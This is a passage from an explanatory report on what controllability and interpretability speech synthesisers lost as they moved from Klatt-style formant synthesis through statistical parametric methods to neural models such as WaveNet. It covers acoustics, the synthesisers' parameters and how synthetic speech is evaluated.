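# What interpretability and control were lost when speech synthesis became neural

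## What is a speech synthesiser, and what does it mean to control or interpret one?

A speech synthesiser is a machine or program that produces artificial speech. Most today are text-to-speech systems, which turn written text into audio. They read screens aloud for blind people, give phone assistants and game characters a voice, and produce test sounds for phoneticians' experiments on hearing. Engineers controlled the early computer synthesisers by setting named quantities, such as the pitch of the voice in hertz (cycles per second). Neural synthesisers have since replaced them and sound far more like people, but most of the numbers inside them have no agreed meaning, and many of the old settings are gone. To judge how much that matters, we need a little acoustics and a definition of control that a system can fail to meet.

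### From a word to a waveform

In *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis*, Tan, Qin and colleagues (2021) divide a modern synthesiser into three parts. Text analysis turns the text into a description of its pronunciation. An acoustic model turns that into a description of sound, and a vocoder turns the description of sound into a waveform, the series of air-pressure values that a loudspeaker plays. Some newer systems combine two or all three of these parts, but the process is easiest to follow when they are separate.

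Text analysis first spells out anything people don't pronounce as written, so "1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine". Then it finds the phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of the language. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, "speech" becomes "s p iy ch". Those four symbols identify the word but don't specify how long the vowel lasts, whether the voice rises or falls on it, how loud it is or whose voice it is. The acoustic model supplies these details. It may output a short list of measurements for every few milliseconds of sound or, in most neural systems, a mel-spectrogram, which shows energy over time and frequency, with frequency on a scale close to human hearing. The vocoder then adds the fine detail of the sound wave.

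*Modern Speech Synthesis for Phonetic Sciences* (Malisz, Henter and colleagues, 2019) describes speech synthesis as an axis running from text through linguistic features, phonemic features, vocoder parameters and spectrogram to waveform. Each step has to fill in information that the text lacks. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits of linguistic information per second. One second of audio, at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, takes 256,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the difference in information because neighbouring samples in a recording are highly redundant, but the waveform still contains the speaker's identity, the emphasis and the sound of the microphone, which are missing from the text.

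Many recordings can be correct readings of the same text, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *FastSpeech 2* (2020), which introduced a fast neural synthesiser, lists pitch, duration, volume and prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech) among the things that vary, and notes that text alone cannot fully predict them. A person, a rule that a person wrote, or a network using patterns from its training recordings must therefore determine the rest, and most of the argument about control is about which of these does so.

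The axis also shows where a person can intervene. At the text end, they can only reword. Further along, a phonetician can swap one phoneme for another or, at a later stage, shift a resonance of the voice. At the far end, they can cut and splice the waveform. Each intervention is possible only if the system computes that stage. For example, a synthesiser that goes from text to spectrogram without computing vocoder parameters has no resonance value to shift.

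### Source and filter in one vowel

Most of the quantities that people used to set come from the source-filter model, which the Swedish speech scientist Gunnar Fant described in 1960. The model treats speech as a sound source shaped by a filter. The vowel in "speech", which phoneticians write /i/, illustrates both the source and the filter.

Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, describe the source as follows. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, opening and closing the gap between them and releasing regular puffs of air. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. It is roughly 80 to 300 Hz in ordinary adult speech. The puffs carry energy at F0 and at every whole multiple of it, and these components are called harmonics. For example, a voice at 100 Hz has harmonics at 100, 200, 300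 Hz and so on. F0 fixes the frequencies of all the harmonics, so nobody can move one without moving the rest.

The filter is the vocal tract, the air-filled passage from the vocal folds to the lips. Like an organ pipe it has resonances, and these are the formants (F1, F2, F3 and upwards). For a plain tube closed at one end the formula is short:

F*n* = (2*n* − 1) × *c* / 4*L*

Here *c* is the speed of sound and *L* is the length of the tube. The phonetics textbook chapter *Speech sounds* calculates a first formant of 519 Hz for a man's vocal tract of 17 cm. In practice it is nearer 500 Hz, and the next two formants are near 1500 and 2500 Hz. These are the formants of the neutral vowel at the start of "about". Moving the tongue, jaw and lips changes the shape of the tube, which shifts the formants fairly independently of one another.

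Those shifts produce the different vowels. In Princeton University's *Nominal male vowel speech sounds and first three formant frequencies*, a table drawn from measurements that Peterson and Barney published in 1952, the vowel of "beet" (the same /i/ as in "speech") has formants at 270, 2290 and 3010 Hz. For "boot" they are 300, 870 and 2240 Hz. The first formants are almost the same, so the two vowels differ mainly in F2, which is more than 1400 Hz lower in "boot". These figures are averages for men. The full data set covers 76 men, women and children, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Create formant table (Peterson & Barney 1952)*, and the values vary with the speaker's size. In the textbook's recording of a woman saying "speech", the /i/ has formants near 400, 2600 and 3000 Hz.

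A formant has a frequency and a bandwidth, which is the width of the resonance 3 decibels below its peak. Wider formants are flatter. The spectral envelope is a smooth curve drawn over the tops of all the harmonics, and the formants appear in it as humps.

When the source has an F0 of 100 Hz and the filter has the formants of "beet", the harmonics at 300, 2300 and 3000 Hz come out strongest because they are nearest the formants. If F0 doubles to 200 Hz, the harmonics spread out and different ones lie near the formants. The envelope doesn't move, so a listener hears the same vowel at a higher pitch. The web page *Source-filter Theory* demonstrates this by combining each of two sources with each of two vowel filters. In all four combinations, the source determines the pitch and the filter determines the vowel.

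None of the three consonants in "speech" uses the vocal folds, so the word has an F0 only during the vowel. In "s", the source is the hiss of air forced through a narrow gap, and only the part of the tract in front of the gap filters it. A synthesiser built on the model therefore needs moment-by-moment settings for whether the voice is on, how much noise to add, and the values of F0 and the formants. There are few of these settings, and each means something to a phonetician. *An Overview of Affective Speech Synthesis and Conversion* (2022) gives this ease of parameter control as a reason engineers preferred the model to simulating the movements of the mouth.

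### Four tests of control

Setting F0 to 200 Hz for that vowel is an example of parameter control, which means setting a named quantity to a chosen value and expecting that value in the output. Four tests determine whether it works.

- *Accuracy*: the value asked for is the value obtained. Software that measures pitch should find 200 Hz in the output, or something close.
- *Independence*: nothing else changes. The vowel is still /i/, it lasts as long as before, and the voice still sounds like the same person.
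- *Range*: extreme values work too, including values that are rare or absent in the recordings from which a system learned.
- *Repeatability*: the same input gives the same output every time.

These tests for comparing old and new synthesisers are this report's own, because the field has no settled standard. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate text-to-speech, describes the testing of controllability up to 2021 as exploratory, with few systematic metrics.

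A perfect score is not always desirable. The source-filter model treats source and filter as independent, which is partly an idealisation. Fitch and colleagues note that the two interact in real voices, for example in falsetto singing when F0 comes close to a formant, so a synthesiser that copies people faithfully might fail the independence test. Physics also limits range, whatever the synthesiser's design. At an F0 of 400 Hz, the lowest harmonic is already above the 270 Hz first formant of "beet", which leaves that resonance almost nothing to amplify.

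Repeatability conflicts with the one-to-many problem. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) argues that a good system should be able to produce a range of plausible readings of one text. In informal listening, the researchers found that the model they studied, Bark, produced unusually varied readings of the same text. This variation is useful for audiobooks but a nuisance in laboratory work that needs repeatable speech. Lack of repeatability may also be the easiest failure to repair, since a user can often fix the random numbers used in sampling, if the software exposes them.

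The tests are most precise for quantities with units, such as pitch and duration, which can be measured directly. *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024) lists what people now want to control: prosody, timbre (the character of a voice, such as its apparent age or nasality), emotion, speaking style, language and the acoustic surroundings. Listeners or a classifier must judge whether speech sounds "sad" or "formal", so accuracy for these qualities depends on how far judgements agree.

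### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Control is what a person can do to a system, and interpretability is how much of it they can understand. Interpretability can take at least three forms, and a system may have one without the others. The *settings* may have meanings, so that a dial marked F0 sets F0. The *intermediate values* may be readable, so that a phonetician who stopped the program halfway could work out from them what sound was coming. Or people may understand the *computation* well enough to explain why the program produced a value of 180 Hz rather than 170.

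A rule-based formant synthesiser is interpretable in all three ways, because people wrote its rules. If a neural network predicts F0 and the formants instead, the settings and intermediate values remain just as legible, but the reasons for them are hidden in the network's weights. A spectrogram is a middle case. A trained eye can find the formants in it as dark bands, but no single cell holds F0 or F2, so a person can read these values but has no simple way to set them. Conversely, a network can have a pitch control that works well and be opaque everywhere else, which may be enough for someone who only wants a higher voice.

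### How researchers score synthetic speech

Most published scores measure how good the speech sounds, usually how natural, and not control or interpretability. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) says that naturalness has no universally agreed definition but generally means how closely the speech resembles a human's.

The mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of listeners' ratings of single utterances on a five-point scale. It is not an absolute measure. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. MOS figures from different studies are therefore poor evidence of progress.

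In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), listeners compare several versions of the same sentence side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022) explains that listeners judge the versions against a labelled reference recording, and that the set also contains an unlabelled copy of the reference and some deliberately degraded "anchors" that calibrate the scale. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the ADAPT research centre's summary of follow-up work by the same three researchers, reports that they recommend MUSHRA over MOS until a better method is available.

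Word error rate measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the score is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the text. It catches severe failures but includes the recogniser's own mistakes. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that systems trained to minimise it become more monotone. Some laboratories measure how long listeners take to tell which of two similar words they heard, on the theory that poor speech takes longer to process.

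A synthesiser with no working settings could score highest on all of these measures. The closest commonly used measure of control is F0 error, the distance between the pitch curve of the output and that of a reference recording. Yang and colleagues object that it ignores rhythm, stress and loudness and correlates weakly with listeners' judgements. These are serious flaws in a measure of prosody, but F0 error is still adequate for checking whether a pitch setting worked, provided the requested curve is used as the reference.

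### The generations of synthesiser

Formant synthesis, the earliest method relevant here, has used rules to set the source and formant values over time since the 1960s. The Klatt synthesiser became its best-known form. Concatenative synthesis, which joins stored pieces of recorded speech, became more common in the 1990s. It lost most of the adjustable settings but had a real human timbre. In the 2000s, statistical parametric synthesis used a statistical model, at first usually a hidden Markov model, that learned from recordings to predict F0, spectrum and duration for a vocoder. Neural networks began to replace that model around 2013 but still predicted the same kinds of parameters. A larger change began in 2016 with WaveNet, a network that generates the waveform directly, followed in 2017 by Tacotron, which converts characters to a spectrogram. Since about 2023, systems such as VALL-E have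 treated speech as a language-modelling problem, predicting a sequence of codec tokens, which are learned codes that each represent a short stretch of sound. Yang and colleagues call synthesisers based on large language models the dominant kind today, and several of them, including Qwen3-TTS, start from a model that first learned to write text.

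## What could people set and read in synthesisers before neural networks?

Formant synthesis gave its users a setting for almost every quantity in the source-filter model. *Software for a cascade/parallel formant synthesizer* (Klatt, 1980) explains how the Klatt synthesiser works and includes the FORTRAN code in an appendix. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program for psychologists and phoneticians who needed exactly specified sounds for experiments on hearing. Its users therefore supply numbers rather than text, and the program calculates a waveform from them.

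There are 39 numbers. About half describe a particular voice and normally stay fixed, while a user might vary as many as 20 over time to match an English utterance. The program takes new values every 5 milliseconds, which Klatt thought frequent enough for even the fastest formant movements. These are the main settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Rate of vocal-fold vibration | 0–500 Hz |
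| AV | Strength of voicing | 0–80 dB |
| AH | Breath noise made at the larynx (aspiration) | 0–80 dB |
| AF | Noise made at a narrowing in the mouth (frication) | 0–80 dB |
| F1 | Frequency of the first formant | 150–900 Hz |
| F2 | Frequency of the second formant | 500–2500 Hz |
| F3 | Frequency of the third formant | 1300–3500 Hz |
| B1, B2, B3 | Bandwidths of those three formants | 40–500 Hz |
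| A2 to A6 | Levels of formants two to six in noisy sounds | 0–80 dB |
| FNZ | Frequency that the nasal passages weaken | 200–700 Hz |

Klatt included the ranges mostly to catch typing errors and beginners' misunderstandings. He told users that they might have to change the ranges for unusual sounds.

For the vowel of "beet", Klatt suggested moving F1 from 310 to 290 Hz and F2 from 2020 to 2070 Hz, while keeping F3 at 2960 Hz. Voicing is at about 60 dB, and F0 falls steadily from perhaps 130 to 100 Hz. The F2 values are more than 200 Hz below the average Peterson and Barney measured for men, because Klatt took his figures from his own speech.

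Voicing and breath noise start at the larynx and pass through the whole vocal tract, so the program sends them through a *cascade*, a chain of resonators in which each feeds the next. A cascade gives the formants the right relative heights without further settings. Hissing sounds and the bursts of consonants such as "t" start further forward, and a cascade models them badly, so they go through a *parallel* branch, where every resonator receives the noise directly and has its own level. To make an "s", for example, the user turns on only the sixth resonator, at about 4900 Hz. For an "f", which has no prominent resonances, the noise bypasses the resonators.

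A switch sends everything through the parallel branch instead. This makes vowels slightly less accurate but lets the experimenter make sounds that no mouth could produce, such as a vowel with a single formant.

### One resonator in numbers

Each formant in the program is a digital resonator, which calculates one output sample at a time from the current input and its own last two outputs:

*y*(*n*) = *A*·*x*(*n*) + *B*·*y*(*n*−1) + *C*·*y*(*n*−2)

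Here *x* is the input and *y* the output. The three constants follow from the frequency *F* and bandwidth *BW* that the user has set, and from *T*, the time between samples:

*C* = −exp(−2π·*BW*·*T*)

*B* = 2·exp(−π·*BW*·*T*)·cos(2π·*F*·*T*)

*A* = 1 − *B* − *C*

Klatt's program runs at 10,000 samples per second, so *T* is 0.0001 seconds. With a bandwidth of 60 Hz, moving a formant from 500 to 700 Hz changes the constants as follows:

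| *F* | *BW* | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 60 Hz | 0.096 | 1.867 | −0.963 |
| 700 Hz | 60 Hz | 0.187 | 1.776 | −0.963 |

*C* depends only on the bandwidth, so it stays the same. When the resonator is tuned to 500 Hz, a single click makes it ring with a cycle every 20 samples, each about 69 per cent as high as the one before. At 700 Hz a cycle takes just over 14 samples, but the sound dies away at the same rate per millisecond because the bandwidth hasn't changed.

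The calculation also works backwards. A person who had only *B* and *C* could recover the bandwidth from *C*, then use it with *B* to recover the frequency. Every number in the resonator has a known meaning or follows from numbers that do.

Even so, the synthesiser's controls aren't fully independent. In a cascade, each resonator also raises or lowers the level of everything above its own frequency. By Klatt's rule, the amplitude of the higher formants changes with the square of the lower formant's frequency, so moving F1 from 500 to 700 Hz makes the others about 6 dB stronger. A real vocal tract behaves the same way. An experimenter who wants to change only F1 has to use the all-parallel version and set the levels by hand.

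The pitch is also slightly inaccurate. The program starts each puff of the voice on a whole sample, so a request for 130 Hz, which would need a puff every 76.9 samples, produces either 129.9 or 131.6 Hz, depending on the rounding. Klatt warned that listeners might hear the pitch change in steps during a long, slow glide, but he didn't think the problem serious enough to justify a higher sampling rate.

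### Copying a word by hand

Users could understand what each setting did and still not know what value to give it. Klatt advised them to start from a recording, because an "unnatural, marginally intelligible synthetic utterance often results" when they rely on theory alone.

His example is a woman saying "string". The user first makes a spectrogram to find when each sound begins and ends, then runs programs that estimate F0, loudness and the formants. Next the user adjusts the synthesiser until F0 is within 2 Hz of the recording, the formants are within about 5 per cent and their relative heights are within 2 dB. The user compares the synthetic speech with the recording every 10 milliseconds while the sound is changing and every 50 milliseconds while it is steady.

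Klatt could not get every value he needed from the measurements. The formant tracker missed F3 in "string", so he worked out its position from individual spectra. Bandwidths are hard to measure in natural speech because irregularities in the voice source obscure them. He set the bandwidths of the "s" by trial and error. He also noticed breath noise in the speaker's voice and added it 3 dB below the voicing.

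With 20 settings changing every 5 milliseconds, a half-second word needs 2,000 values. Klatt's laboratory reduced the work by drawing each setting as a line on a graphics tablet, usually as a few straight segments. In Klatt's experience, a copy that matched the spectral peaks to within a couple of decibels, and reproduced F0 and loudness accurately, was virtually indistinguishable from the recording. He reports no listening test of this, but if he was right, the settings were sufficient to describe natural speech, and people lacked a quick way to find the values.

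### Rules that choose the values

A text-to-speech system can't copy a recording of every sentence, so researchers wrote rules to choose the values. Acoustics Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive Part B* has recordings of early attempts that Klatt collected. They include a 1959 sentence that the phonetician Pierre Delattre made using rules he kept in his head, and the output of John Kelly and Louis Gerstman's 1961 computer program, the first to synthesise speech from phonemes. Rules for prosody followed in 1968, according to Acoustics Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive Part C*. Systems that accepted ordinary text arrived in the 1970s, and the book chapter *Text-to-Speech Synthesis* names MIT's MITalk as the best known.

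The last step of such a system is easy to follow. Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory's *Parameter generation and synthesis* describes a program that looks up a value for each of Klatt's settings every 5 milliseconds and uses a default value when no rule supplies one.

In 1984, Digital Equipment Corporation launched DECtalk, a commercial system that drew heavily on Klatt's work. It was sold as a box costing about $4,000, and its default voice was modelled on Klatt's own. *DECtalk Software* (Hallahan, 1995), written from inside the company, describes a later version that converts text to speech in stages, with output that a person can read at each stage.

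The first main stage turns spelling into phonemes. It has an exception dictionary of more than 15,000 words and over 1,500 pronunciation rules, and it uses context to read "Dr. Smith lives on Smith Dr." correctly. The next stage sets timing and pitch. One rule lengthens the last stressed phoneme in a clause, and others make the pitch rise at the start of most clauses and fall at the end. The program then looks up each sound's formants, bandwidths and source levels in one of two tables, one for male voices and one for female voices. It sends a new set of values to a Klatt synthesiser every 6.4 milliseconds.

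Users could intervene at several of these points. A command typed into the text could change the speaker, set the rate to 200 words per minute or select the other pronunciation of a word like "console". Each of the nine voices was a set of numbers, including *average pitch*, *pitch range*, *breathiness* (the amount of noise mixed into the voice) and *assertiveness* (how quickly the pitch fell at the end of a clause). Another, the *formant scale factor*, multiplied the first three formants, as if the speaker's vocal tract had become shorter or longer.

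If DECtalk stressed the wrong syllable, an engineer could look for the rule responsible. But the program was large, with about 160,000 lines of code and more than 30 person-years of work behind it, and Hallahan calls the pronunciation stage its most complicated part. The stress rules applied in a fixed order, each acting only on syllables that earlier rules had left alone, so an engineer who changed one had to consider the others. Any single rule was much easier to understand than the behaviour of all of them together.

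Rules also could not supply knowledge that nobody had written down. The sentence "Tim is leaving?" can express surprise that it is Tim or surprise that he is leaving, and a speaker would stress a different word in each case. DECtalk could not determine which was meant, so it raised the pitch at the end and stressed neither word. Hallahan defends neutral intonation on the grounds that it "sometimes sounds boring, but at least it does not sound foolish".

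### Equal steps from "pa" to "ba"

Phoneticians used synthesisers of this kind to make a series of syllables that differ in one respect by equal amounts, which no human speaker can do. The difference between "pa" and "ba" in English depends largely on voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate. Klatt describes a "pa" with 5 milliseconds of burst and 40 of breath noise, so voicing begins 45 milliseconds after the start of the burst. An experimenter who starts the voicing 5 milliseconds earlier in each syllable, and shortens the breath noise to match, gets a continuum from "pa" to "ba". For finer steps, the experimenter can set the program to update its values every 2 milliseconds.

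Continua like this one provided evidence for categorical perception. Listeners hear "pa" for several steps and then, quite abruptly, "ba". They also find it hard to tell two neighbouring steps apart on the same side of the boundary, even though the physical difference is as large as it is between neighbouring steps across the boundary. In *The speech synthesis phoneticians need is both realistic and controllable* (2019), Malisz, Henter and colleagues credit synthetic continua with this finding and cite experiments on voicing that Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson published in 1970, a decade before Klatt's program. They add that synthetic speech made possible the motor theory of speech perception, which holds that listeners recognise speech through the movements that produce it.

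These experiments depend on the independence test. If the pitch had changed along with the voice onset time, nobody could have said which of the two the listeners were responding to. The experiments also depend on repeatability, and Klatt found a problem with it. His program makes the burst and the breath noise from random numbers, and one short stretch of random noise may be louder than another or have an odd peak in its spectrum. One syllable in the series could then stand out for a reason unrelated to voicing. Klatt suggests either restarting the random numbers at the same point for every syllable, so that all of them contain identical noise, or making several versions of each syllable and averaging the listeners' responses.

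Klatt's laboratory software also assembled the listening tests. One command put the syllables in random order for listeners to identify, and others paired neighbouring syllables to test whether listeners could tell them apart. *KlattSyn*, a browser version of the synthesiser, still shows the settings in labelled boxes with their units, including some newer settings such as flutter.

### What the signal lacked

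Formant synthesis allowed all this control, but Malisz and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 review by Stephen Winters and David Pisoni, say that its signal has too few of the cues people use to recognise speech. They describe it as hard to understand and slow to process because it overburdens the listener's attention. This is a particular problem for phonetics, since a result obtained with such speech may not hold for natural speech.

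Klatt's figures look better. Trained phoneticians with no experience of synthetic speech heard 337 syllables generated by his rules, and identified over 98 per cent of the vowels and 95 per cent of the consonants. Hallahan likewise reports that DECtalk products achieved the highest intelligibility scores on the market, although he worked for the company that sold them. These results contradict the review less than they seem to, because an expert who concentrates on one syllable at a time can identify its sounds correctly and still find a page of such speech exhausting.

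Klatt's synthesiser lacked some of the cues in natural speech. At 10,000 samples per second, it couldn't produce anything above 5000 Hz, but the energy of a real "s" is centred near 6000 Hz. Its resonator at 4900 Hz imitated only the lower edge of that sound. Klatt cited tests in which removing the higher frequencies made no measurable difference to intelligibility, but those tests used natural speech, which has many other cues. His voice source was also simpler than real vocal folds, and he suspected that this made the speech sound less natural. Steady vowels repeated too exactly and could sound mechanical, especially at the higher pitches of women's and children's voices, though adding a little breath noise helped.

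More settings could have dealt with some of these faults, but someone would have had to work out the rules for each new setting by hand.

### Why joined recordings offered so little control

Concatenative synthesis avoided the problem by using recorded speech. Early systems stored one recording of every *diphone*, a stretch containing the transition from one phoneme to the next. Hallahan counts about 1,500 of them in American English. The later method, unit selection, keeps hours of speech and searches it for the best sequence of pieces. *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (Zen, Tokuda and Black, 2009) explains that the search minimises the sum of two costs, one for how badly each piece fits the sound required and one for how badly neighbouring pieces fit each other. The program never calculates F1 or breath noise, so it has no setting for them. It can't produce a vowel halfway between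 two recorded ones because it has no such recording to retrieve, and Malisz and colleagues say this is why phoneticians largely avoided the method. Changing the style of speech meant making new recordings. IBM did so for several styles, but such recordings are difficult and expensive to make.

Pitch and duration were a partial exception. Hallahan wrote in 1995 that nobody could accurately modify the pitch of a diphone, but a year later the MBROLA project released a diphone synthesiser that let users set both pitch and duration by adjusting the stored waveforms. Malisz and colleagues describe MBROLA as the only concatenative system that phoneticians could use. It offered no comparable control over formants.

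### Averages in place of rules

Statistical parametric synthesis restored the missing parameters and let a computer learn their values. *Speech Synthesis as A Statistical Machine Learning Problem* (Tokuda, 2011) describes the method as the source-filter model plus a statistical acoustic model. The acoustic model is usually a hidden Markov model, which represents each phoneme as a chain of states, most often three or five. A state might correspond to the beginning, middle or end of a vowel. For each state, the model stores the average value of every parameter, how much it varies, and how long the state tends to last.

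The average has to suit the context. The vowel in "speech" varies with the sounds around it, whether the syllable is stressed, how near it is to the end of the phrase and much else. The English version of HTS, the software that Zen and colleagues describe, uses dozens of such facts, including the two phonemes on each side and a guess at the part of speech. No collection of recordings contains every combination, so the system uses decision trees to group similar cases.

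A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To find the F0 of a vowel, the system might check whether the syllable is stressed, then whether it is the last in the phrase, then whether the preceding consonant is voiced. The answers lead to a group of training examples, and the system uses that group's average. It has separate trees for F0, duration and spectrum because each depends on different facts.

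The decision tree kept much of DECtalk's interpretability. A person who wanted to know why the system chose 180 Hz could follow the questions down the tree and look at the examples at the end. However, a DECtalk rule recorded what a phonetician believed about English, while an algorithm chose the tree's questions because they divided one speaker's recordings well. The tree can show which group a vowel belongs to, but it gives no phonetic reason why that group has a high pitch.

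If the system simply used the average for each state, the parameters would jump from one value to the next like a staircase. The model therefore also stores the average *change* in each parameter from frame to frame. The system then looks for the curve that best fits both kinds of average, which means solving a set of linear equations:

*W*ᵀΣ⁻¹*W* *c* = *W*ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*

*c* is the curve the system solves for, *μ* contains the averages, Σ contains the variances, and *W* is a matrix that calculates the changes in the curve. Dividing by the variances gives an average more weight when the training examples varied little. The equations have one solution, so the same text and settings always produce the same curves.

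### Where the formants went

F0 and duration remained explicit quantities after this change. The model predicts an F0 for each voiced frame and a length for each state, so a user can raise the F0 or lengthen a state before the system produces any sound. Zen and colleagues list separate control of spectrum, excitation and duration among the method's advantages.

Most systems described the spectral envelope with mel-cepstral coefficients, so formants were no longer available as settings. These coefficients represent the envelope as a sum of ripples along the frequency scale used in a mel-spectrogram. The first coefficient gives the strength of a ripple that completes half a cycle across the spectrum, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. One comparison that Zen and colleagues cite used 24 coefficients.

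A formant is a peak in the envelope where many ripples add up. To raise F2 by 100 Hz, a user would have to change most of the coefficients at once, each by a different amount, and the system doesn't record where F2 started. No single coefficient corresponds to the height of the tongue or the opening of the jaw. A phonetician can still convert the coefficients back into an envelope, plot it and find the formants by eye, but people had lost the ability to set formants several years before neural networks entered the field.

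Cepstral coefficients were probably chosen for convenience. A computer can calculate them for any frame of any recording, while tracking formants requires decisions that it often gets wrong. Klatt had warned that his own formant plots contained extra and missing points. A patient phonetician could correct such errors when there were only a few minutes of speech, but a model that learned from hours of recordings needed measurements nobody had to correct. In 1999 Alex Acero instead combined formant analysis with a hidden Markov model. Several groups used line spectral pairs, another description of the envelope, which were better suited to averaging but could make the synthesis filter unstable.

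The vocoder then turned these parameters into sound. The simplest kind used a regular train of pulses for voiced sounds and white noise for everything else, which made the speech buzz. STRAIGHT, which Hideki Kawahara and colleagues published in 1999, reduced the buzz. It describes speech by its F0, a smooth spectral envelope and the proportion of noise in each frequency band, so a voice can be partly noisy, as real voices are. WORLD (2016), by Masanori Morise and colleagues, uses the same three kinds of information, and a few neural systems still generate parameters for it (Acoustics Today, 2022). In both vocoders, a user can change F0 without changing the envelope.

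### Sliders for whole voices

The statistical model also brought controls that formant synthesis lacked. Because it represented a voice as a large set of averages, a computer could change them all together.

*Adaptation* makes the system imitate a new speaker, a task that Klatt's user had to do one word at a time. The system starts with an average voice trained on many people. From a few minutes of the new speaker's speech, the computer estimates a small number of linear transformations, each of which shifts a whole group of averages. This works with little data because sounds missing from the new recordings shift along with related sounds that are present. Zen and colleagues report that adapted voices could equal or surpass voices trained on a single speaker, even when hours of that speaker's recordings were available.

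*Interpolation* blends models of two speakers, or of a sad and a happy style, in a ratio the user chooses. The voice changes continuously with the ratio, but it changes as a whole, so a phonetician can't use interpolation to vary voice onset time alone.

With many speakers there are too many ratios to set, so researchers looked for a smaller number of sliders. In the *eigenvoice* method, a computer compares the models of many speakers and finds the few directions in which they differ most. Each direction becomes a slider that a user can move to create new voices. According to Zen and colleagues, these sliders are hard to use intuitively because usually none of them has a specific physical meaning. In *multiple regression*, listeners rate recordings for qualities such as age, brightness or emotion, and the computer learns how the model's averages change with each rating. Each slider then controls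 a named quality, but the ratings have to be collected first, and the sliders are only as precise as the listeners' judgements.

Zhen-Hua Ling and colleagues tried to recover more physical control. Klatt had rejected synthesis from movements of the tongue and lips because it needed far more computation and wasn't precise enough for experiments. Hallahan added that nobody knew how to work out those movements reliably from sound. As Zen and colleagues describe it, Ling's system avoided that difficulty by learning from data on both movements and sound. Its hidden Markov model stored articulatory and acoustic features side by side, along with linear relations between them. To generate speech, it predicted the movements and the sound jointly. A user could alter the movements according to a phonetic rule, for example by raising the tongue, and the acoustic parameters would change to match. The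 cepstral coefficients still had no articulatory meaning of their own, but the model had learned how they changed with the articulatory features. The method requires recordings of a speaker's articulators in motion, which are much scarcer than recordings of speech.

### Why averaged speech sounds muffled

Speech from these systems was smooth and intelligible but muffled. Zen and colleagues attribute the muffling to the vocoder, the inaccuracy of the statistical model and *over-smoothing* (the loss of detail through averaging).

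Storing cepstral coefficients instead of formants makes over-smoothing worse. Suppose a vowel occurs twice in the training recordings, once with F2 at 2000 Hz and once at 2200 Hz. A system that stored formants would average these to a single sharp resonance at 2100 Hz. Averaging cepstral coefficients has the same effect as averaging the two spectral envelopes in decibels. Each envelope's peak coincides with a slope of the other, so the average has either one lower, broader peak or two small ones. Averaging hundreds of examples flattens the formants further, and smoothing the parameters over time then removes some of the remaining variation.

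Engineers first tried to sharpen the formants with a filter at the end. This helped, but too much filtering made the voice sound artificial and less like the original speaker. Tomoki Toda and Keiichi Tokuda had more success. They measured how widely each parameter varies over a whole natural sentence, which they called the *global variance*. Their system then penalised curves that were too flat, so that it chose one that fitted the averages and also had a natural amount of variation. This made the formants clearer but also introduced some artificial sounds.

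In the Blizzard Challenges of 2005 and 2006, competitions in which every team built a voice from the same recordings, listeners preferred one statistical system to its rivals and understood it better. Zen and colleagues nonetheless concede that the best unit selection sounded better than the best statistical synthesis. Unit selection occasionally produced a bad join that could spoil a sentence, whereas the statistical systems were consistently a little dull.

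## What replaced those parameters in neural systems, and which controls went with them?

Neural networks first replaced the decision trees of statistical parametric synthesis, and users kept all their settings. Wu, Watts and King (2016) describe Merlin, an open-source toolkit from the University of Edinburgh that makes this change and leaves almost everything else the same. They reasoned that averaging over groups of training examples was making the speech worse, and that a network is a more powerful way to predict numbers than a tree.

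In their test system, the network receives 491 numbers for every 5 milliseconds of speech. Most of them encode answers to the kind of question used in a decision tree. The last nine describe the position within the current phoneme and its duration. The network's output includes 60 mel-cepstral coefficients, the logarithm of F0, the amount of noise in each frequency band and whether the frame is voiced. A vocoder, either STRAIGHT or WORLD, then turns this output into sound. A user can still lengthen a phoneme before the network runs, or double F0 before the vocoder runs.

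Neural systems lost the explanation for each value. The questions in a decision tree explained why it produced an F0 of 180 Hz. The simplest Merlin network has six hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about six million weights, and no short path through them explains the value in the same way.

### WaveNet and pitch as an input

Also in 2016, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, got rid of the vocoder. Their network, built at Google DeepMind, generates the waveform one sample at a time. From the samples so far, it calculates a probability for each of 256 possible values of the next one. The program draws a value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the waveform and starts again, 16,000 times for each second of speech. In symbols:

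*p*(*x* | *h*) = ∏ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *h*)

Here *x* is the waveform and *h* is any further input, such as information about the text.

A conventional vocoder assumes that the voice is steady within a short window and that a linear filter, described by the spectral envelope, shapes it. Van den Oord and colleagues blame these assumptions, which real speech breaks, for noisy sound and missing detail. WaveNet does without the filter, so it has no envelope to reshape and no noise proportions to raise. Its users therefore have no setting that would move a formant or make the voice breathier.

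Pitch and timing remained explicit inputs in the text-to-speech version of WaveNet. Separate models predicted log F0 and phoneme durations, which the network received along with other linguistic features. When the researchers left F0 out, the network sometimes stressed the wrong word. They thought this happened because it had access to only the last 240 milliseconds of its own output, too short a span to learn the pitch pattern of a phrase. Supplying the F0 curve fixed the problem.

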